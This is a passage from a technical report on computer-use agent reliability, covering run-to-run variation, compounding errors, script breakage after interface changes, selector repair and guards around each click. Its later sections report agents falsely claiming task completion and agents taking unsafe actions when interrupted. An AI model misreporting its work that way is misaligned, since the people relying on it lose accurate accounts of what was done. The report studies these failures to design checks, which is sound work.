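A test can also grade an agent's progress through a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Grading subgoals helps developers tell whether an agent is bad at typing or at clicking, which a failed final check doesn't show and which they need to know because the two problems have different fixes.

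### Why two runs of the same task differ

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. The serving software turns the model's scores *v*ᵢ for the possible next tokens (small pieces of output) into probabilities, using a setting called temperature, *T*:

P(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a token that leads to a click on the Supplier field has a score of 2, and one that leads to the Contact field has a score of 1. If these are the only candidates, the model picks Supplier 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks Supplier every time. But Rabanser and colleagues note that users cannot adjust the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

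Even at temperature zero, the scores can change slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues list this effect and two others, citing 2025 work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The other two are that the size of a server's batches varies with demand and that its chips may run parts of a calculation in a different order each time.

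Such tiny differences change the output only when two tokens are almost tied, but the runs can then diverge quickly. One different token can lead the agent to click a different control and get a different screenshot, from which it plans its next action. In a long task, there are many chances for this to happen.

The software can also differ between runs. A page may load slowly, so the agent gets a screenshot of a half-empty form, or a pop-up may appear between the screenshot and the click. XLANG Lab built six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks around screens that keep changing, including a booking page with a moving pop-up. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent works. Other changes are accidental. XLANG Lab warns on its *OSWorld* page that eight Google Drive tasks in the original test may fail during set-up because of network changes.

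Researchers usually try to remove accidental changes from the test environment. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 web services so that layouts stay fixed and sites don't block the agent as a bot. This makes comparisons fairer, but it probably makes agents look more consistent than they would be on live sites.

Users add variation by wording the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction in their tests and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. A clerk who writes "record this bill" one day and "enter this invoice" the next may get different results.

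### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the task. Then the chance of success is

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 318-step task only 4% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% raises the completion rate for the 318-step task to about 73%. To complete 99% of 318-step tasks, the agent could fail only about once in 32,000 steps.

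The number of steps depends partly on the agent. Claude Opus 4.8, also taking one action at a time, needed an average of 190.5 steps on OSWorld 2.0. If each step had a 99% chance of success, a task of that length would succeed about 15% of the time.

Measured success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks. XLANG Lab attributes most failures to agents forgetting a constraint, missing a message, guessing when they should have asked, or skipping a final check, rather than to basic trouble with controls.

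It is also a poor assumption that checkpoints are independent. If Claude Fable 5.1 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.9%, it would have passed all of them on about 0.1% of tasks. It actually did so on 41.7%. Some tasks go entirely right and others go wrong in several places, perhaps because an early misunderstanding spoils much of what follows.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

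The formula also assumes that agents never fix their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined records of 1,259 runs in *When to Intervene?* to see how often agents do. Of these, 986 came from OSWorld-Verified, where the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Two models independently marked errors in the records, and three researchers checked every one. They counted an error as recovered if the record showed that the agent resolved it without outside help. In one case, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site.

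The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% on OSWorld (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on the web tasks (66 of 201), but both the agents and the tasks differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. Half of the timed recoveries on OSWorld took two steps or fewer, but one took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on OSWorld, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

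If *r* is the chance of recovering from an error, the formula becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it would complete a 318-step task 4% of the time. Recovering from 54.8% of its mistakes would raise that to 24%, and Sonnet 4.5's higher recovery rate would raise it to 34%. An agent can therefore become much more reliable by recovering from more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

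A rough calculation suggests that adjusting for recovery matters in practice. The OSWorld runs averaged about 1.2 errors over roughly 30 steps, or an error on about 4% of steps. At that rate, the formula predicts 29% success without recovery and 57% with it. On the official leaderboard, the three models score 35.6%, 62.9% and 63.3%, an average of 54%. The close match is partly luck, because the number of steps is approximate and not every error matters equally.

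Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors. They still completed 20.6% when they recovered from none, so some errors were harmless. Recovering from only some errors gave 18.0%, no better than recovering from none, which suggests that one uncorrected mistake can be enough to make a task fail.

Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from recovery within a task. After recovering from one error, the agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy to fix, so an agent that fixed one once would probably fix it again whether or not it had learned anything.

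If we could predict which errors an agent won't fix, a person or program could step in. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict this from the task and up to five recent steps. It flagged 59% to 75% of the errors that would remain unresolved, depending on the model.

### Succeeding on every attempt

A company that hands the same job to an agent every day needs to know how often it will succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and *p*ₜ is the chance of success on task *t*, then

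pass^k = average of *p*ₜᵏ over all tasks

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds, or the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ₜ)ᵏ. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on both:

| Agent | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

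An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that succeeds half the time on every task. With the first agent, a company can use a trial run to find the tasks it can't do and give those to people. A trial run doesn't help with the second agent, because every task is equally likely to fail.

Erratic agents benefit more from retries than consistent ones. Simular's Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori. A version that makes ten attempts at each task and selects one scored 69.9%. Repeated attempts work on a test computer that Simular can reset, but in live accounts they could create duplicate invoices.

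Most published scores don't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run. Its pass^5 would be 47% if it had an 86% chance of success on every task, but 86% if it always succeeded on the same 86% of tasks. The single run is consistent with either value and anything in between.

Agent S3's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of its pass^2. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the variance of a run's score is the average of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) divided by the number of tasks. With 369 tasks, that average is about 0.08, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds and the next attempt at the same task fails. Subtracting it from 62.6% gives a pass^2 of about 54%, compared with 39% for an agent equally likely to succeed on every task. So Agent S3 was fairly consistent, but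 roughly one in eight of its successes would be followed by a failure on the next attempt. Ten runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, so the true pass^2 could be quite different.

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to zero where they could. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Every model could complete far more tasks at least once than it could complete every time. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

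The consistency score is probably too high. With only five runs, chance alone makes an agent look consistent on some tasks. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more. The measure may also explain part of this result, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. Artificial Analysis likewise found that weaker models fail consistently across repeats.

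These results may not carry over exactly to computer-use agents, because the τ-bench agents called functions instead of clicking on controls, and the GAIA agents could run code. The study also used only one agent design per test, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already behind the leading ones. The most relevant finding for invoice work may be that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works alone.

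## How scripts and agents cope when the software changes

Software vendors rename buttons, move fields and add steps without consulting the people whose scripts depend on them. There is strong evidence that these changes break scripts, but the evidence for the common view that agents simply adapt is thinner and more mixed.

### How a change breaks a script

If the vendor renames the Amount field "Total" in the form used by the invoice script from the start of this report, the script looks for a text box called Amount, finds none, waits until its time limit runs out and stops with an error. Moving the field doesn't break the script, because the selector relies on the label. But if a script selects the field as "the third text box" and the vendor adds a Discount field directly above it, the script types 500 into Discount.

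The script also times out if a new dialog, such as a notice about tax settings, covers the Save button, or if the page takes longer to load than the time limit allows. If the vendor moves the Status menu to a second page, the script looks for it on the first page and fails. If the vendor adds a confirmation page after Save, every step in the script still works, but the software never records the invoice. Only the final check for "Invoice saved" catches this.

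A break is loud if the script stops with an error, usually because a selector finds nothing, and silent if a selector finds the wrong control and the script carries on. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) gives an example from a form for registering a car. A recorded test selects "Male" by its index, as the third element in the form. If the developers remove the name field at the top, the test selects "Female", which is now the third element. The test stops a few steps later, but only because it checks for a warning about the empty name field and that warning no longer appears.

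The choice of tool also affects whether a script stops with an error when the software changes. When a selector matches several elements, Selenium, another widely used library for driving browsers, uses the first one. If an update adds a duplicate button, a Selenium script may therefore click the wrong one, while a Playwright script stops because it requires exactly one match.

Timing can make a script match the wrong element even when the page has not been redesigned. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that enters two children's ages on the travel site Agoda. After the script picks the first child's age, that child's menu stays in the page for a moment. The script then looks for the second child's age, "7 years old," and finds the entry in the first child's menu. That menu disappears before the click, which causes an error. If it had stayed longer, the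 script might have changed the first child's age.

### How often scripts break, and why

Hammoudi's study gives the most detailed count of why recorded tests break. She recorded tests for the first version of each of eight open-source web applications, then ran them on each later version in turn, noting why each test failed and repairing it by hand before moving on. Across 453 versions she found 1,065 causes of breakage, and selectors accounted for 73.6% of them. Part of the study also appeared as a paper with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella.

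| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Selector: an attribute such as an ID or name no longer matches | 44.5% |
| Selector: the control's place in the page has changed | 23.2% |
| Selector: the visible text has changed | 5.9% |
| Values: the form rejects an input, needs a new one or no longer offers a choice | 15.2% |
| Pop-up boxes added or removed | 5.0% |
| Page reloads added or removed | 3.6% |
| Session time limits changed | 2.6% |

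These are shares of causes, not of failed runs. A single selector can combine a name, a position in the page and an index. If all three change, Hammoudi counts three causes, which probably makes selectors look somewhat worse than they are. The figure for visible text depends partly on how often the recorder chose text, so a low figure doesn't show that text is a safer basis for a selector.

Each new version introduced an average of about 2.4 causes of breakage for roughly 45 tests, so a single update usually did limited damage. *WATERFALL*, a repair method by Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco (2016), takes advantage of this by working through the versions between two releases instead of comparing the releases directly.

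Failures build up quickly if nobody repairs the scripts. Zhang and colleagues took tasks that people had recorded on 120 popular websites in mid-2023, turned the longest task from each site into a Selenium test, and ran the tests on the live sites in late 2024. All 120 tests failed, many for several reasons. Poorly chosen selectors contributed to 99 of the failures, out-of-date inputs such as past dates to 42, and changed workflows to 30.

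This result may exaggerate the effect of ageing, because the researchers could not run the tests on the 2023 sites and some of the tests may never have worked. Their second measurement avoided this problem by first repairing every test until it passed at least twice. About six months later, they ran all 120 tests again, and only 22 still passed. If tests broke at a steady rate, half of them would have broken within about two and a half months. These were long tasks on busy consumer sites, so a script for a company's accounting package may well last longer.

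Minor interface changes that seemed to be side effects of other work were the main cause of 50 of the 98 new failures. Some of these changes altered or removed IDs and the attributes that developers add for testing, which testers usually consider the safest to use in a selector.

Evidence about office automation is much weaker. The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break* advises companies to keep people available for repairs because automations inevitably break, and it blames scripts that map the layout of a screen. TechTarget's *Effective QA practices for RPA bot maintenance* likewise describes bots as easy to record and easy to break. Both are trade-press accounts rather than measurements. Web tests are a reasonable guide to how office automations break, since both kinds of script depend on selectors, but their failure rates may not apply to office automation.

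Recording a script also seems to postpone some of the work. In *Capture-Replay vs. Programmable Web Testing*, Leotta, Clerissi and colleagues compared recorded tests with hand-programmed ones on six web applications. Zhang and colleagues report that, in this comparison, the recorded tests took less work to create but more to maintain.

### Repairing a selector by similarity

A script can often find a changed control without a language model. It stores several attributes of the control, such as its type, ID, text and position, instead of a single selector. When the page changes, the script compares every element on the new page with these attributes and takes the best match.

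Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, call their version of this method Similo. The score of a candidate *c* for a stored target *t* is

*S*(*c*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · simᵢ(*t*, *c*)

where simᵢ is the similarity of attribute *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Similo uses 14 attributes. It gives a weight of 1.5 to those that tend to survive updates, such as the ID, the visible text and the text of neighbouring elements, and 0.5 to the others. Some attributes have to match exactly. Position scores 1 if the control has not moved and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 100 pixels.

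Suppose the vendor renames the Save button "Save invoice", moves it 60 pixels to the right, and puts a new "Save draft" button in its old place. The table shows how both buttons score on four attributes. Text similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer label. Turning "Save" into "Save invoice" takes 8 edits, and the longer label has 12 characters, so the similarity is 0.33.

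| Attribute | Weight | "Save invoice" | "Save draft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element type | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ID | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Visible text | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Position | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Weighted total (maximum 5) | | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The script correctly picks "Save invoice". But if the vendor has also changed that button's ID, the button's score drops to 2.2 and the script picks "Save draft", which scores 2.6. It then saves every invoice as a draft and reports no error.

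A threshold can prevent this. If the script accepts only scores of at least 3.0, it makes the first repair and stops with an error in the second case. A threshold of 2.5 would accept the wrong button, and one of 4.0 would reject even the correct repair. No threshold works in every case, though. If the form had no "Save draft" button and the ID had changed, "Save invoice" would be the right choice, but a threshold of 3.0 would reject it because it would score only 2.2.

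A real case from the shopping site AliExpress shows a limit of thresholds. The site had shortened the link "Home & Garden" to "Home". In a simplified calculation with four equally weighted attributes, Nass and colleagues found that "Home Improvement" scored 3.21 and the correct link only 3.12. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct link would also accept the wrong one. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up might help. A minimum lead of 0.5 would stop the script here and would also prevent the mistaken "Save draft" repair while allowing the correct repair.

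Nass and colleagues tested Similo on 598 elements from the home pages of 40 of the most visited US websites, comparing each page with an archived version one to five years older. A selector that spelled out the full path to an element from the top of the page failed for 79% of elements, and the best single selector, produced by a method called Robula+, failed for 35%. A vote among five selectors would have failed for 24%, even if it always chose correctly whenever at least one selector was right. Similo failed for 12% and took about three milliseconds per element.

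This is a large improvement, but the kind of failure also changes. Similo always returns its best match unless it has a threshold, so each of its 72 failures was a match to an element that the study's check counted as wrong. Many of the ordinary selectors' failures would have raised an error instead. The researchers also chose only elements that were present in both versions of a page, so the experiment can't show how often Similo picks a substitute for a control that no longer exists, which is the script's equivalent of a hallucinated control.

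Nass and colleagues suggest that a threshold would also help when a page is still loading and the right control may not be there yet. If the best score is below the threshold, the script waits and searches again. They say the threshold is difficult to choose and leave that to future research.

They also acknowledge that a more tolerant script is worse at detecting faulty changes, and consider this acceptable for tests of whether a user can complete a task. The risk is harder to accept in a script that handles money. If the vendor replaces "Save" with "Save and pay", a script that matches buttons by similarity may treat the new button as the old one with a longer label.

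### Whether agents adapt

An agent doesn't need a stored selector, so a new ID or a moved button shouldn't affect it the way it affects a script. To test how well agents cope, researchers need to give them the same task on different versions of the software.

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different periods of web design. The data and the 231 goals stay the same across versions. People succeeded on about 97% of tasks in every version. Agents using small open models (4 to 12 billion parameters) did far worse, and some agents' performance depended heavily on the design.

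Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version of the software, when it received screenshots with numbered boxes over the controls. With the accessibility tree, its success rate varied less, from 19.4% to 27.5%. This counts against the argument by Sager and colleagues that visual conventions make screenshots the more stable input. However, about three quarters of the goals need no visual information, which favours text, and larger models may read unfamiliar designs better.

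Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent achieves in at least one version and fails in at least one other. For Qwen-3 4B, a text model, it was 75%. They take a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure, but luck could produce the same rate. The model succeeded on 20.4% of tasks overall, and if it had that chance of success on every goal in every version, with one attempt at each, the expected flip rate would also be about 75%.

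In their experiments, training Qwen-3 4B on the oldest version alone lowered its success rate on the fifth, a modern design, from 18.8% to 9.7%. The trained model succeeded on 23.0% of tasks in the oldest version, so it had become more like a script, tied to one version of the software. Training on the first five versions raised its success rate on the sixth, which it had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

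GPT-5, a stronger model, did much better with help. To collect training examples, Ishmam and Marino gave it plans that people had refined using only one version of each site. It completed 757 of 768 tasks across all six versions. They also gave it the desired outcome of each task, so the result doesn't show how well it would do unaided, but it suggests that a plan written in general terms can still work after a redesign that would break a list of selectors.

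Other benchmarks test disturbances instead of redesigns. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and incoming calls, to 207 web and phone tasks. They tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The disturbances reduced every agent's success rate, with relative drops of between 13.8% and 78.6%.

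The best agent's success rate, counting the best of three attempts at each task, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. This measure probably understates the relative drop for a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, the single-attempt rate would have fallen from about 48% to 34%, a relative drop of 28% instead of 17%.

Timing problems did the most harm, cutting success by 35.3%. Misleading or contradictory content cut it by 26.7%, changes in how controls respond by 23.1%, and purely visual changes by 16.0%. Agents therefore seem to have a different weakness from scripts. They handled a new look or a moved button, which can break a script's selector, relatively easily compared with delays and interruptions. Incoming calls and notifications on the phone reduced success to zero.

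The design around the model also affects how well an agent copes with disturbances. Two phone agents that used GPT-5.5 each completed 14 of 35 tasks under normal conditions. With disturbances, one completed 9 and the other 3. The sample is small, but it shows that a capable model doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope.

Disturbances also made the agents less safe. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of runs without disturbances, but in 78.6% of runs with them. When an unexpected dialog appears, a script usually stops, while an agent can look for another way to finish the task and may find a harmful one.

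Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *D-GARA*, likewise found that permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts substantially reduced the success of Android agents. Agents can dismiss these pop-ups, however, and much less is known about how today's strongest agents handle lasting changes such as a redesign. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) criticises existing robustness research for concentrating on artificial or passing changes.

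*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests lasting changes more precisely. Its mock websites can replace a single control while keeping the instruction and the conditions for success the same. For example, a train-booking page can offer either a pop-up calendar or a field where the agent has to type the date in the right format. Comparing the two would show how much the new control alone affects success, but the published results combine the original and altered tasks.

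Those results do show how often agents fail silently. The websites log each meaningful event, such as choosing a fare or adding an item to a basket, so Emelyanov and colleagues could compare what an agent reported with what it had done. In the worst case, an agent reported finishing all 152 tasks, but they could confirm only 59% of them from the log. A clerk relying on that agent's reports would have no reason to check the other 41%, whereas a script that can't find the Save button at least produces an error.

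## Fixed checks on a model that chooses every action

Mistakes in the code that passes screenshots and actions between a model and the software can make even a strong model fail. Developers can fix these mistakes without retraining the model, and they add guards in the same code.

### What goes wrong between the model and the software

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, built MALVA, a library of such failures. They collected about 2,000 problem reports from GitHub on 40 open-source agents for websites, desktops and phones. Filters and a manual review reduced these to 208 candidates. For reports that developers had closed, the researchers studied the discussion and the fix. They turned the open reports into 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times. This process confirmed 99 failures. For each one, they searched the other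 39 agents for the same mistake and reproduced the cases they found, which brought the total to 335.

The failures fall into 11 patterns. The last column gives the share of the 40 agents in which each pattern appeared.

| Stage | Pattern | What the code does wrong | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing (88 failures) | Observation hallucination | Accepts a control or a finished task without evidence that it exists | 33% |
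| | Target grounding error | Ties the intended control to the wrong element or position | 38% |
| | State exposure gap | Leaves out something that affects the click, such as a window on top | 18% |
| Planning (104) | Progress check failure | Lets the model repeat an action that changes nothing | 65% |
| | Escalation boundary failure | Treats a barrier, such as a test meant to keep out bots, as an ordinary page | 5% |
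| | Context budget overflow | Sends the model more text or images than it can accept | 48% |
| Acting (82) | Tool schema mismatch | Can't read the model's action or doesn't recognise its name | 63% |
| | Parameter semantics error | Changes the request, for example by scrolling 500 pixels instead of 200 | 25% |
| | Missing execution preconditions | Acts before a window or field is ready | 33% |
| Reporting back (61) | Temporal feedback mismatch | Reports success before the screen has caught up | 20% |
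| | Lifecycle propagation failure | Mishandles the end of a session or window, for example by continuing to use it | 58% |

The agent did something wrong in 86.6% of the failures. In 119 of these, more than a third of all failures, no error stopped the run. The study started from known problems, so these figures don't show how often a click fails. The number of failures in each pattern also depends on what users happened to report first. The share of agents affected is more informative, and 90% had at least two of the patterns.

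One of the failures is a clear case of a hallucinated control. AppAgent, which operates phones, numbers the elements it detects on the screen and has the model choose one. It had detected 66 elements, but the model output "tap(70)". The code tried to fetch element 70 without checking the length of its list, and crashed. A guard could have rejected the call, returned an error stating that there were only 66 elements, and let the model choose again.

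Code like this can also fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. Most of the 40 agents are written in Python, which counts list positions from 0 and reads position −1 as the last item. A program that subtracts one from the model's number would therefore tap the last element on the screen when the model outputs "tap(0)".

The second case involves UI-TARS-desktop, an agent from ByteDance. A user asked it to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its own main window but left a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. It typed the message successfully because nothing covered the text field. Then the model gave the coordinates of the send button, which was visible through the status window. The operating system delivered the click to the status window, so the message never went out. The coordinates were correct, but the code didn't check which window would receive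 the click.

### Naming a target so that code can check it

AppAgent's error was easy to detect because the model had identified its target by number, and code can check whether a number is on the list. Code can't check a coordinate the same way, because a click lands on whatever is at that point.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, gave ten open-source agents 14 web tasks in which the page changes after the agent has looked at it. In five of the tasks, the layout changes, for example when a subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click or a late advertisement moves an item. The seven agents that click at coordinates went wrong in all five, while the three that act on page elements went wrong in none. If an element had gone, these three agents' actions usually failed instead of hitting something else. One of the seven, Midscene, reads the structure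 of the page but clicks at coordinates, so reading the structure alone does not protect an agent.

Code can sometimes turn a coordinate into a target it can check. The system in *Secure-CUA* (2026) looks up which live element lies at the proposed point and tests whether the agent may act on it. This would not work on a drawing canvas, which often has no elements to look up.

A valid reference can still be wrong. The check catches an invented number only if it falls outside the list. If the model had made up the number 40 instead of 70, AppAgent would have tapped element 40.

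A reference can also be out of date. In the invoice form from the start of this report, Save is the fifth control. Suppose a Discount field appears above Amount while the model is deciding what to do, and the code numbers the controls again. Number 5 is now the Status menu. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this error by tying each reference to one element and looking that element up again just before the action. If the page has removed or replaced the element, the code rejects the action, whereas the similarity methods for repairing scripts would look for a control with a similar name.

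Sometimes the element stays the same but the result of clicking it changes. In another of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. It sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. The Buy button is still the right element, so a check on the reference passes. All ten agents went wrong in every task where a value such as a price or stock level changed.

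### Six checks around one click

The pseudocode below lists the main checks on a single click in the order they run. "Reject" means the code sends no click and gives the model a fresh view of the screen. The five-second and three-failure limits are only examples.

```
click(call):
    if call is not a valid click:              reject "malformed"
    target = live element that call.ref stands for
    if target is missing or replaced:          reject "no such control"
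    point = an uncovered point inside target
    if there is no such point:                 reject "covered"
    if the screen differs from the last view:  reject "screen changed"
    send the click to point
    if call.expected appears within 5 seconds: return "confirmed"
    add 1 to the failures of this call
    if it has failed 3 times:                  stop and ask the clerk
    return "click sent, result not seen"
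```

The first check is on the format of each action. One agent in MALVA crashed when the model wrote "x=331 y=79" because its code required a comma between the numbers. Another sent a correctly formed action whose text was still a placeholder, so the check has to cover values as well as punctuation. Clear instructions help the model avoid format errors. When Wang and colleagues gave models a tool guide based on mistakes in earlier runs, the share of desktop calls that the code rejected as malformed fell from 17.37% to 1.36%.

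After confirming that the target exists, the code has to find a point on it that a click can reach. This check would have stopped UI-TARS-desktop from clicking its own status window. The check can also be too strict. LaVague, a web agent in MALVA, rejected a usable control because something covered its centre, although other parts were free. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a related guard that lets the agent send clicks and keystrokes only if it can first bring the intended window to the front.

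The fourth check tests whether the screen has changed since the model last saw it, and developers have to decide which changes count. Before a click at coordinates, Wang and colleagues' code checks whether the desktop's size, the visible windows, their stacking order, the active window or the window layout at the target point have changed. A new ticket price changes none of these. Jiang and colleagues' stricter guard records changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the model is choosing an action. If it has recorded any by the time the click is due, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

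They added the stricter guard to a sample agent from OpenAI that had gone wrong in all 14 tasks, and ran each task ten times. With the guard, the agent never acted on an outdated page. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no difference, presumably because the model can't react to a change it hasn't seen. But every task contained a change, so even a guard that blocked all clicks would have scored perfectly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements that refresh could cause needless interruptions. For the invoice form, comparing only the field values and the Save button might be a sensible compromise.

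### Checking the result instead of the report

After the click, the fifth check looks for the expected result. Without it, the system relies on the agent's own report, which is often false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites that researchers had deliberately made harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete at the end of 99–100% of their altered runs, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in about 65% of their runs, of which 55% and 58%, respectively, had failed.

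In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to Amazon. The researchers made the network return a false success message. The agent accepted it and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that runs several agents side by side. The system failed 125 tasks and reported success on 111 of them.

The code between the model and the software can also cause false reports. Gemini-browser, a browser agent in MALVA, reported that it had saved a file when it had not written one. Another agent, cua, returned "success" as soon as it sent a keystroke, before the screen changed, so the model's next view still showed the old state.

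Wang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "success": the system sent the input, or the input had the intended effect. Their agent can add a step that waits for a certain state, such as a ticked checkbox, before continuing. If the state doesn't appear, the code stops the remaining actions and reports how far it got. When an agent clicks Save on an invoice and doesn't see the result, the software may have saved the invoice but been slow to show it, so a second click could create a duplicate. For actions like this, the limit of three failures in the pseudocode should be one, and the agent should search the list of invoices before it tries again.

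The usefulness of the fifth check depends on the result it looks for. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) lists expected results by type of action. Typed text should appear in its field, a toggle's label should change, and an export should produce a new file, a success message or a new window title. These rules work in most software, but some are weak. For example, a click on a menu should make a new element visible, which would also happen if the agent opened the wrong menu. A stronger test for the invoice would look it up in the accounts and compare the supplier and the amount. The openJiuwen agent similarly reads saved documents back from disk, since a file can differ from what the application displays.

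### Stopping when nothing changes

The sixth check, for progress, addresses the most widespread pattern in MALVA. The agent computer_use_ootb had to choose an option from a drop-down menu. It opened the menu and took a screenshot, but taking the screenshot closed the menu. The screenshot showed a closed menu, so the model opened it again, and the cycle repeated endlessly. Each action was reasonable given the screenshot, so only code that compares one step with the next would detect the problem.

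The openJiuwen agent counts identical failures rather than repeated actions, because an agent may have good reason to click "Next page" ten times. If a call keeps failing in the same way, openJiuwen first warns the model and then refuses the call. It also counts the edits in each window since the last save, because models lose track of unsaved work.

This agent completed 93.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. The gain can't be attributed to the guards alone, because the agent also inspects the machine before it starts and can use code instead of clicking. Its instructions include about two dozen general rules, most of which the team wrote after seeing a failure. If those failures came from OSWorld-Verified, part of the gain may not carry over to other software.

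### The gap between looking and clicking

The screen can still change after the last check. Jiang and colleagues define the problem by writing Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that an action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The action is at risk if

Bind(*a*, *s*_check) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_use)

where *s*_check is the page the agent looked at and *s*_use is the page it acts on. For the ticket, the first value is $500 and the second is $700.

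Without guards, the delay between screenshot and action is mostly the time the model takes to choose an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found that this delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A check just before the click reduces the gap to the time between check and click, which Jiang and colleagues measured at about 0.13 seconds. Their guard added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

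A simple model shows how much this helps. If relevant changes occur at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one change in a gap of Δ seconds is

P(change) = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

If a screen changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during a 6.51-second gap is 10%, compared with 0.2% for a 0.13-second gap. Over 30 clicks, the chance of at least one such change is about 96% with the longer gap and 6% with the shorter one. Most screens probably change less often in ways that matter, but the longer gap is still riskier when changes are less frequent.

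Developers can't close the gap completely, because browsers offer no general way to check a page and click on it in a single step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers add one. The agent would send a click with a condition, such as "the price is still $500", and the browser would click only if the condition held.

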